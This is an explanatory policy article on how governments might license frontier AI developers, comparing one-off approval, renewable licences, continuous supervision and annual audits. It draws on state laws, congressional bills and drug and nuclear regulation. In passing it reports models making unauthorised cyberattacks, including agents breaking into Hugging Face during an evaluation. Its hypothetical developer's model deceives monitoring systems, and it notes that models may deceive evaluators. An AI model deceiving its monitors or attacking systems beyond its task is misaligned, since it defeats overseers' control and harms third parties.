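# Licensing Frontier AI Developers: One-Off Licences, Renewal, Continuous Supervision and Annual Audits

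## What a licence, an audit and continuous monitoring each require

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in the United States none of them needs a government's permission to train or release a model. Proposals to change this range from licences and continuous inspection, as in nuclear power, to a yearly audit by an outside auditor. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and all three define "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,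 or by evading the control of its developer or user.

Pressure for federal rules grew during 2026. In December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that frontier models had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". It also reported that the heads of the largest companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and that Democrats would have a chance to write binding rules once they take over Congress in January. People in this debate use terms loosely, and "license" in particular can mean quite different things.

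### Can the authority say no beforehand?

A licence is a legal permission that a company must hold before it may do something, and that the authority can refuse. The power to refuse distinguishes a licence from weaker schemes, many of which also forbid a company to operate until it has completed some paperwork.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the facts in the statement change. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement identifies the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts but doesn't show whether the model is safe. Illinois has a yearly version, and the penalty for skipping it is $1,000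 a day plus the fees owed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and a company that ignored it for a whole year would owe $365,000 plus the fees.

Disclosure requires more substantive information but still leaves the release decision with the company. California's law, reproduced in an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish their own safety framework explaining how they identify, measure and limit severe risks. They must also publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its release.

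In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer meets a standard or keeps its published commitments. Even if the auditor's report is damning, the company can release the model unless another rule prevents it. Liability applies later still, by making a company pay for harm it caused. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have put a duty of reasonable care on developers and let the attorney general seek damages when a breach led to critical harm. The governor vetoed the bill.

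The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is a strong power but not a licence, because a developer could release a model unless the Secretary intervened, whereas a licensing law would make the developer wait for approval. The same bill would also let a new under secretary of commerce license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

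### The choices inside a scheme

If a government does want the power to refuse, it has to decide what the permission covers: the company, a data centre, a single training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model), the finished model, or its release. Nuclear regulators license each site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines several of these options. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs and might later need approval for each one, with a further approval step at release. Data centres would report how their chips are used so that nobody could train a large model in secret. An auditor could check by sending cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy on an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

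The next choice is when to scrutinise a model. Belfield wants scrutiny before training because people often find out what a model can do only after the run has finished, when it may already be dangerous to use and worth stealing. But before the run there is no model to test, so the regulator has only forecasts. Internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company, comes between training and release. California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not trigger the release-day report. Both states ask large developers for a separate summary of any assessment of internal-use risks, normally every three months.

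A permission can run with no end date, lapse on a fixed day, or lapse when something changes. The last option seems to suit a product that its maker keeps altering, but someone must decide how much change counts. California leaves this largely to the developer, which must explain in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report.

A safety framework gives the regulator evidence of how a company generally behaves, or at least how it says it behaves. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so it supports one particular decision. Belfield proposes that developers write a safety case for each large training run, covering the capabilities and risks they expect, their security arrangements and their testing plans. Operators of nuclear power plants already produce something similar.

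Somebody then has to read it, whether the company's own staff, officials, or an auditor the company hires. Illinois has the company hire an auditor, but bars the two from holding a financial interest in each other or tying the fee to the result. Under a stricter discussion draft in Congress in June 2026, licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, with full access to records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

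The penalty for a breach matters as much as these requirements. A fine leaves the model running, but a regulator that can withdraw a licence can stop the activity. Belfield suggests intervening even earlier by denying uncooperative companies the large stocks of advanced chips that frontier training needs.

### Covering the company or covering the model

Every scheme also needs a trigger, a rule determining who must comply. A model-based trigger is usually based on the amount of computation used to train the model. A company-based (or "entity-based") trigger is based on a characteristic of the firm, such as its spending. Lawmakers could also regulate particular uses, such as hiring or lending, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this approach is poorly suited to the most serious risks. If training has left a model inclined to deceive people, a business that rents it is unlikely to notice.

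Their case against the model-based trigger starts from OpenAI's release in September 2024 of o1, a model that gets better answers by computing for longer when a user asks it something. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold for training computation. Training computation no longer tracked capability as closely as the bill's drafters had assumed. It is also hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. If one model invents a better design for the next, and the next needs far less computation as a result, it is also unclear whether the new model should have the same regulatory status as the old one.

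More fundamentally, some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign state, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast both with drug makers, whose pills do not usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory. They would therefore cover any firm that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

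Belfield defends compute thresholds on the grounds that they can be applied before a training run starts. A developer knows in advance roughly how much computation the run will take, but the resulting model's capabilities may be a surprise. Belfield acknowledges that he is assuming more computation will remain the main driver of progress, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if that assumption failed.

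The company-based trigger seems more robust for deciding whom to cover. Spending is also known in advance, and the list of firms at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. A developer might split itself into subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of disregarding such arrangements. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a more serious weakness, which is that a rule for big spenders will miss dangerous capabilities if they spread to cheap models. They say they have no very good answer to this. They may also be a little optimistic that their approach avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Under one version of it, a company would report at regular intervals and before any "major decision" likely to bring a large gain in capability, so someone would still have to determine which decisions are major.

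The state laws mix the two approaches. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations (about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4) is a "frontier developer". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles some but not all of the arguments above. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

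These thresholds cover different firms. A start-up that raises $3 billion and spends most of it on one enormous model, while selling almost nothing, would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a framework. The $1 billion spending test would cover it. That test would also cover a company that spends $2 billion a year on many models, each just under 10^26 operations, but the state laws would not apply to that company at all. A supermarket chain with vast revenue and no frontier model falls under neither the state laws nor the spending test. A revenue or spending threshold also spares small companies the paperwork if it is set high enough.

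### One developer, four designs

Larch, a hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue, starts a training run in January and finishes in April. From May its engineers use the model to write code, and in July Larch releases it to the public. In October Larch trains the model further, which makes it much better at working alone for long stretches. In November staff discover that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring systems.

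Under one-off approval, Larch files a safety case before January, and the regulator can approve the run, ask for more, or refuse. If the law also has a release gate, independent testers examine the model before July, and the regulator can demand further tests or safeguards before approving the release. No further reviews are scheduled after that. October's training needs a fresh approval only if the result counts as a new model under the law, and the regulator learns what happened in November only if a separate rule requires Larch to report it.

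Suppose Larch instead holds an operating licence that expires every 31 December. The licence covers the company, so Larch can train, release and retrain models without further approval as long as it meets the conditions. In December it must account for the whole year, including the November discovery, and the regulator can renew the licence, add conditions or refuse renewal. If the regulator can't suspend a licence early, a problem that surfaces in February could wait ten months for a decision.

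Continuous supervision means officials monitor the company between formal reviews and can demand information at any time. They could see the test results in April, ask in May what the model can reach on Larch's internal network, and question the October training while it is still being planned. But they would need to know what to ask for. Supervision alone does not include a veto, so officials who object to what they find in June can block the July release only if the law also lets them withhold a licence or issue an order.

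The annual audit is the design that can follow an existing statute, since Illinois will require one from 2028. Larch writes its own framework and hires an independent auditor, who reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larch publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Law firms' summaries of the Act differ on the audit's scope. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering the framework requirements, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations generally, along with the controls for meeting them. On either reading, the auditor checks whether Larch complied, not whether the model is safe, so a company that closely follows a weak framework could get a good report. Under this design, nobody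 can delay the July release. If November's deception materially raised catastrophic risk, the state would learn of it before receiving the audit report, because a separate Illinois rule requires developers to report such incidents within 72 hours.

| Design | Can the authority refuse beforehand? | What the checker examines | When the next check comes | Larch's October training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
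| One-off approval | Yes, before training or release | A safety case or test results for one model | No set date | Escapes review unless the law calls it a new model |
| Renewable licence | Yes, at the start and at each renewal | The company's record and plans | When the term ends | Comes up at the December renewal |
| Continuous supervision | Only if the law adds a licence or a veto | Whatever officials ask for | At any time | Officials can question it beforehand, if they know of it |
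| Annual audit | No | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | Once a year | Comes up in the next audit |

As of December 2026, the annual audit is the only one of these four designs that any American legislature has enacted for frontier developers, and the audits have not begun. The lawyer Jonathan Tam describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and the bills in Congress as not yet law. California's disclosure rules have applied since January 2026, and New York's take effect in January 2027. Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test those models and reduce serious risks, but they don't have to wait for approval. The UK has no statute for licensing these companies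 and has relied on its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with them. China comes nearest to requiring approval before release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could sway public opinion, but these requirements apply to the service and not to training runs.

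## The case for approval before training or release

The argument for requiring developers to get approval first begins with harms that nobody can reverse. Once a company publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and an order to withdraw the model works only if people choose to obey it. Theft has the same effect. *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of a longer white paper, points out that training a frontier model takes far more resources than running one, so many more people could misuse a leaked copy than could have built it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, but it can't recall a pathogen that a customer has already made with the model's help.

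For most software, fixing problems after release is sensible. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the developer can correct it that afternoon and the customer can claim for the loss. The case for prior approval therefore covers only the most severe harms, for which liability doesn't work very well. It comes too late, as Smith noted in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), and it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, at a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion. But the company can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million, and the early release looks profitable.

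The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. It trained the model, ran the internal tests and knows which tests it skipped. Without an approval requirement, an official who suspects a danger has to prove it with information the company controls, while people are already using the model. An approval requirement makes the company show that the model is safe enough, and approval is withheld if the evidence is thin. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) draws on economic models of drug regulation to describe a further effect. A regulator usually wants more proof than the company would, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, and a firm that expects to apply again has good reason to behave well towards the regulator. Frontier developers replace their models much faster than drug companies replace their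 drugs, so this incentive should be at least as strong for them.

### From a white paper to a Senate framework

Licensing became a detailed proposal in 2023, when Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested in the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* that a developer should need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They argued that a release licence might come too late. Someone could steal the model before its release, and companies use models internally and try them out on paid testers well before launch. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer uses them to invent things and sells the inventions.

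A check at public release does not prevent harm that a model causes in testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, reported the following month that the break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Under the development licence, a company would have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Permission to develop a product is less common than permission to sell one, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. In the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

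The proposal supported licensing only where the evidence pointed to potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate, and it raised the concern that licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed whether licensing was "both warranted and feasible right now" among their open questions. They also said it was healthy for readers to suspect bias towards Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, where some of their co-authors worked.

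Two months after the white paper, in September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation with a licensing regime as its first item. Companies building "sophisticated general-purpose AI models (e.g., GPT-4)" would have to apply to an independent oversight body, according to *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, an endorsement by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* describes the body's power to audit applicants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, responded that legislators would first need to define what they were licensing. The senators' own example, GPT-4, shows the need for a definition, because the state laws now in force or about to be start at roughly five times its training computation. A model that seemed an obvious candidate for a licence in 2023 would today fall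 below the threshold for even a disclosure report.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023), but no licensing statute followed. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a later Senate bill, now defunct, from December 2024 that would have created a review office in the Commerce Department and prohibited the deployment of risky models.

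In January 2024, Smith proposed separate licences for the three stages of a frontier model (assembling the hardware, training and deployment), noting that different companies may be responsible for each. Microsoft, for example, supplied the hardware on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Under Smith's scheme, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Each licence could carry its own conditions, such as secure hardware in the data centre, regular tests during training, and monitoring of users' prompts and the model's answers after deployment.

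Smith also considered a simpler version, with a single licence at deployment, granted only if the company had trained the model safely. This would spare officials two rounds of paperwork and give developers a reason to behave well during training. But it would fail if a foreign government stole the model from a badly guarded data centre, because refusing the original developer a deployment licence would then come too late.

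### What drug regulators do, step by step

Many advocates have in mind the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell call its method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company can take the next step. Because the company needs this approval, officials can insist on good trials, which give them the evidence to use their veto sensibly.

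A drug company first tests a new molecule on animals. Before giving it to people, the company applies to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in people who do. The FDA follows the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though less precisely. The company then submits a long dossier on the trials and the manufacturing process, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug for sale. The burden of proof stays with the company throughout, so a missing trial counts against the drug. After approval, the FDA can order further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, revise the label or take the drug off the market.

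Advocates would copy much of this sequence. Developers already save partly trained copies of a model during a run, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing those copies for dangerous capabilities before training continues. Testers, including outside experts, would then examine what the finished model can do and how reliably its developer can control it. The final decision could be to approve release, refuse it, or allow it with safeguards, such as limits on how the model responds to risky instructions. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expect that release with safeguards will often be the right answer.

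A safety case would replace the dossier. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, wants to show that its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon. It could claim that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and support this with tests by specialists who tried hard to extract it. If the model does have the knowledge, Larch must show that its filters block dangerous requests, that its staff would notice a user who got round the filters, and that nobody could steal the parameters and run the model without filters. A regulator who finds one of these steps unconvincing can refuse the application without proving that the model is dangerous.

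Carpenter and Ezell, who know the drug system well, doubt that it would transfer in any simple form. A molecule is an identifiable thing with a registered sponsor, and it stays the same molecule after approval. Regulators mostly know what can go wrong with it. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have built up a whole set of measurements and statistics for that risk. With frontier AI, it is hard to define the product, some of the possible harms have no known probability, harm may spread from one place to another, and several companies may share the work of building and deploying a system. On the other hand, they suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, and frontier AI has fewer than pharmaceuticals. (Whether approval also keeps it that way is a matter for the later section on established companies.)

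Drug approval and the proposals for AI also differ in the weight given to benefits, though this gets less attention. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's side effects against its benefits to patients, and will accept a harsh drug for a fatal disease. The AI proposals mostly concentrate on dangerous capabilities, although Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that decisions on models should also consider the benefits of release. A regulator that examines only risk will find it hard to justify approving a risky model, even one with large benefits.

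### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It builds on an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary version of the scheme. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Gottheimer objected to the order the day it was issued, arguing in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, 2026) that "good actors" had cooperated with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but that nobody could count on every company doing so.

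His bill would make the review compulsory. As MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for the models it covers, in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Before releasing a covered model, the developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, and would need another review after substantially modifying the model. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model.

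That last provision makes the scheme more lenient than drug approval. If the FDA doesn't object to a company's plans within 30 days, human trials can begin, but if it misses its target date for a decision on the finished drug, the drug stays off the market. Gottheimer and Lawler would let silence count as approval at the point where the FDA doesn't. A shortage of staff at the NSA would therefore let models through unexamined, instead of delaying them as it delays medicines at the FDA. The provision protects developers from an agency that leaves applications undecided, which is a reasonable fear. But it also means that the developer doesn't fully bear the burden of proof, because the NSA has to find any problem within 60 days. Unless the regulations pause the deadline while officials wait for answers, a company might even gain by answering slowly.

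The bill's list of dangers is also narrower than the states' definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading its developer's control. If Larch asked for a review on 1 June, the NSA would have to finish by the end of July. It might well discover that the model could break into a power company's network, but it would have no particular reason to look for the model's deception of monitoring systems, which Larch's staff discovered in November.

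Gottheimer thinks the government has to do this work itself because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. In September he presented the bill as a way to avoid stopping AI, saying the aim was to "win the race the right way" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). The bill went to two House committees and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A similar Senate draft, under negotiation in September, would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

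### China's filing system

China already has a form of approval before release. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require security assessment and algorithm filing for most public chatbots. Filing is more than a formality, since the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes a list of the services that have completed it, and companies generally wait for acceptance before they open a service to the public. The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024.

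The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment's pass mark in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. This second limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

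China's experience shows that a government can make companies wait for a decision and still see hundreds of products reach the market. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the assessment deals mainly with a model's output, such as content that incites subversion, discriminates against a group or infringes someone's rights. Judging whether an answer is acceptable is far easier than establishing what a skilled attacker could do with a model. The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

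### When a changed model needs a new approval

Hardly anyone proposes a strictly one-off licence. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a deployment licence would be "granted and sustained" only if the developer met safety standards, and they wanted developers to repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information emerged. Smith called for continuous testing of models already in use. Gottheimer and Lawler would have the NSA review a model again after a substantial modification. Under a rule like theirs, how often the regulator reviews a model would depend largely on what counts as a substantial modification.

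Developers constantly change frontier models. They may train a model further, connect it to a web browser, let it run its own code, rewrite its standing instructions or let it compute for longer before answering. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager note that researchers have drawn new capabilities out of existing models through tools and better prompts, neither of which alters the trained parameters. Requiring approval for every such change would be unworkable. A company that made a substantial change every two months, with each review taking the full 60 days, would spend almost the whole year under review. But if only a new training run requires approval, a change as large as Larch's October training might escape review.

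Legislators could measure the change by computation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply but probably misses the worst cases, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation. A trigger based on capability would be closer to what matters, but someone would have to test the modified model to know whether the trigger applied.

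California instead lets each developer explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would also require developers to publish a report when they deploy a model with a "substantial modification", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If a developer interprets that phrase in its own favour under a reporting rule, the damage is limited because the public only misses a report. Under an approval law, the same interpretation would let a dangerous model be released without review, so leaving the decision to the developer is much harder to defend.

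Drug law offers a better pattern. When an American company changes how it makes an approved drug, a major change needs permission first, a moderate one needs notice to the FDA, and a minor one goes into the annual report. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can also approve a plan for future changes, so that the maker can update the device within agreed limits. A frontier regulator could similarly let Larch release updates on notice alone as long as the model's scores on agreed tests of hacking and biological knowledge stayed below a certain level, and require a new review if they rose above it. The tests would have to be good enough to support this, and they would provide little evidence about dangers they didn't measure.

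The first review could also consider how a model might later be modified. A bill that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published in July defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. Reviewers using this definition would have to consider what a customer or a thief could turn the model into, as well as what it does when they test it. That would be difficult, but it seems unavoidable for an open-weight model, because strangers will modify it and nobody will submit the modified versions for approval.

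### Approval without an agreed test

Critics object that a regulator can't decide which models to approve if nobody knows what a model has to do to pass. The advocates concede much of the premise. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that evaluation methods were at an early stage and still lacked qualities such as objectivity, standardisation and a strong link between the result and the danger. Smith called the science of AI evaluation "very much in its infancy". Methods have improved since then, but no test yet indicates the risk of loss of control in the way that liver measurements indicate whether a drug is toxic.

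Smith replied that poor understanding makes rigorous testing more important. If a company can't tell whether its model would help someone build a weapon, releasing it to millions of people seems unwise. This is a persuasive argument for testing, but it is less useful to an official deciding on an application, because the same reasoning could be used to refuse every model.

More practically, regulators can begin without detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight of how developers meet them, then moving towards specific rules as regulators learn more. A safety case suits this approach because the regulator sets the level of risk it will accept and the developer chooses the evidence. But this leaves more to officials' discretion. Two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same safety case, and a rejected developer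 would have no clear standard to appeal to.

Drug regulation didn't begin with a finished science of testing either. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental method, and how cancer researchers, particularly at the National Cancer Institute, shaped its approach to trials in phases. The FDA's power to refuse approval helped, because companies had to run the trials it specified. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell argue that governments should experiment, and that other forms of regulation and better evaluation methods could help overcome the difficulties of approval. They don't conclude that the power to refuse must come first.

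The advocates' position is strongest when approval depends only on checking for particular dangers. A regulator may not know what would prove a model safe, but it can recognise some failures now. If the NSA's specialists use a model to break into a well-defended network, or get it to supply a missing step in making a chemical weapon, they can recommend against release without a complete theory of AI safety. A pass would mean only that capable people had looked for these dangers and hadn't found them. That is useful for weapons and hacking, where the testers know what they are looking for. It is much less useful for a model that can deceive its evaluators, an ability that Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to test for, because a model that was good at deception might look just like a safe one.

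## The case for operating licences that expire and must be renewed

A regulator that approves a model using imperfect tests may later think the approval was a mistake. If the approval has no end date, the regulator must justify withdrawing it, usually by proving that the company broke a condition or that the danger is serious. When an approval expires, the company must instead show again that it should be allowed to operate. The regulator can judge the application by current standards and refuse it even if the company has broken no rules.

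When a licence expires, a regulator can refuse to renew it because standards have changed, without having to find a breach. The owner of the Edwards Dam in Maine lost its licence this way. Federal licences for hydroelectric dams last up to 50 years, and this one expired in 1993. By then Congress had told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to give fish and wildlife equal consideration with power generation. In 1997 the commission refused to renew the licence and ordered the owner to remove the dam, after its staff found that fish passages would cost more than demolition. But the commission took four years to decide, and the dam ran on annual licences in the meantime.

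An AI regulator could use an expiry date in the same way. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, gets a five-year licence in 2027, and in 2030 researchers invent a much more reliable test for deception. When Larch applies for renewal, the regulator can require its models to pass the new test without having to show that any of them has deceived anyone.

### The National AI Charter framework

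Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, has proposed an expiring licence for the whole AI industry. She said at a hearing in September 2026 that she would seek a "national federal charter" for AI companies, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. On 1 October she published her National AI Charter Act framework, which outlines what a bill would contain. She calls the framework itself a bill, but she had not introduced one by late November.

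*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a framework that would require AI companies to have their charters reapproved every ten years. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller companies and check that all chartered companies kept to the terms. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it could cover thousands of businesses that have never trained a frontier model.

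Executives would certify every quarter of a ten-year charter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was meeting its safety and other obligations. Perjury requires a person to state something they don't believe. If Larch's chief executive knew about the deception that staff discovered in November and still certified in December that the company was meeting its obligations, prosecutors would have a case. They probably wouldn't have one if her staff had kept the deception from her. The framework would make ignorance harder to claim by requiring an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and a board seat for a technical safety specialist.

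Jayapal would also bar companies from owning both AI infrastructure, such as data centres, and AI systems. When asked in December, she said Amazon Web Services would have to divest one or the other, as Saxena (2026) reported in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. Chartered companies couldn't take part in search or social media either, so Google and Meta would have to separate their AI models from their main businesses. Separation might also make it easier to refuse a renewal, because closing a company that only makes models is less disruptive than closing one that also runs other firms' computer systems.

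The framework combines a company licence that comes up for renewal every ten years with the approval of individual models described in the previous section. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities and would then need federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could also order an emergency shutdown.

In the press release *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), Jayapal argues that AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the fact, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter companies from repeating it. She also thinks Congress has been wrong to treat privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and monopoly as separate issues, because lobbyists can then stall each bill in turn. A charter would put all the conditions in one place, and companies would have to meet them to stay in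 business.

Her op-ed, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), begins with a 19-year-old who, by her account, died after ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice about drugs. She would ban models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction, and chatbots that foster emotional dependence in children. These are arguments for strict charter conditions and for the power to shut a company down. The op-ed doesn't mention the ten-year term, and a charter with the same conditions and no expiry date would address most of her concerns.

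Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, endorsed the framework. She argued that AI companies should have to accept public conditions before they can open, as banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to do, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. A few weeks earlier, she had warned that talk of new legal regimes shouldn't distract officials from laws they could already enforce, as Common Dreams reported in *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*. The two positions are compatible because Jayapal's bill would keep existing laws in place and make breaking them a violation of the charter too. But Khan's examples support requiring permission at the start better than they support requiring renewal. In the United States, nuclear operators have to renew their licences,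 but national bank charters and drug approvals don't normally expire.

### How reactors and banks got their terms

The Atomic Energy Act limits a commercial reactor's licence to 40 years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Congress chose that figure for economic and antitrust reasons, not because engineers expected reactors to become unsafe after 40 years. The operator can apply for another 20 years, and later for 20 more. Several reactors already have permission to run for 80 years in total.

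In a renewal review, the NRC concentrates on environmental effects and on whether the operator can manage the ageing of long-lived parts, such as the reactor vessel. It relies on its everyday oversight to keep the other safety requirements up to date, so it does not ask whether it would license the same design today. A reactor can therefore have its licence renewed without meeting the standards for new reactors.

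In Britain, by contrast, a nuclear site licence has no expiry date, but one of its conditions requires the operator to review the plant's safety periodically, in practice every ten years. The operator compares the plant with modern standards, looks for signs of ageing, and makes any improvements that are reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses the review, and it can add licence conditions or direct a shutdown at any time. Jayapal's ten-year interval matches the British one, but a British operator doesn't lose its licence if the regulator finishes its assessment late.

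Banks are the model she cites most often, but their history is awkward for her argument because national bank charters once expired and no longer do. Under the banking law of 1864, charters lasted 20 years. As the first ones neared their end in 1882, Congress let banks extend them for another 20 years with the approval of the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks. Congress allowed a further extension in 1902, lengthened the term to 99 years in 1922 and abolished it in 1927. Since then, a national bank's charter has lasted until the owners dissolve the bank, the bank fails, or the government revokes the charter. Officials can control banks without expiry dates because they supervise them constantly, as the next section describes.

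A charter that closely followed modern banking would therefore have no expiry date. Jayapal could reasonably reply that she is borrowing the conditions and the structural separation from banking, and adding an expiry date because AI changes faster. But she would then need to explain what renewal adds to the round-the-clock oversight she also proposes.

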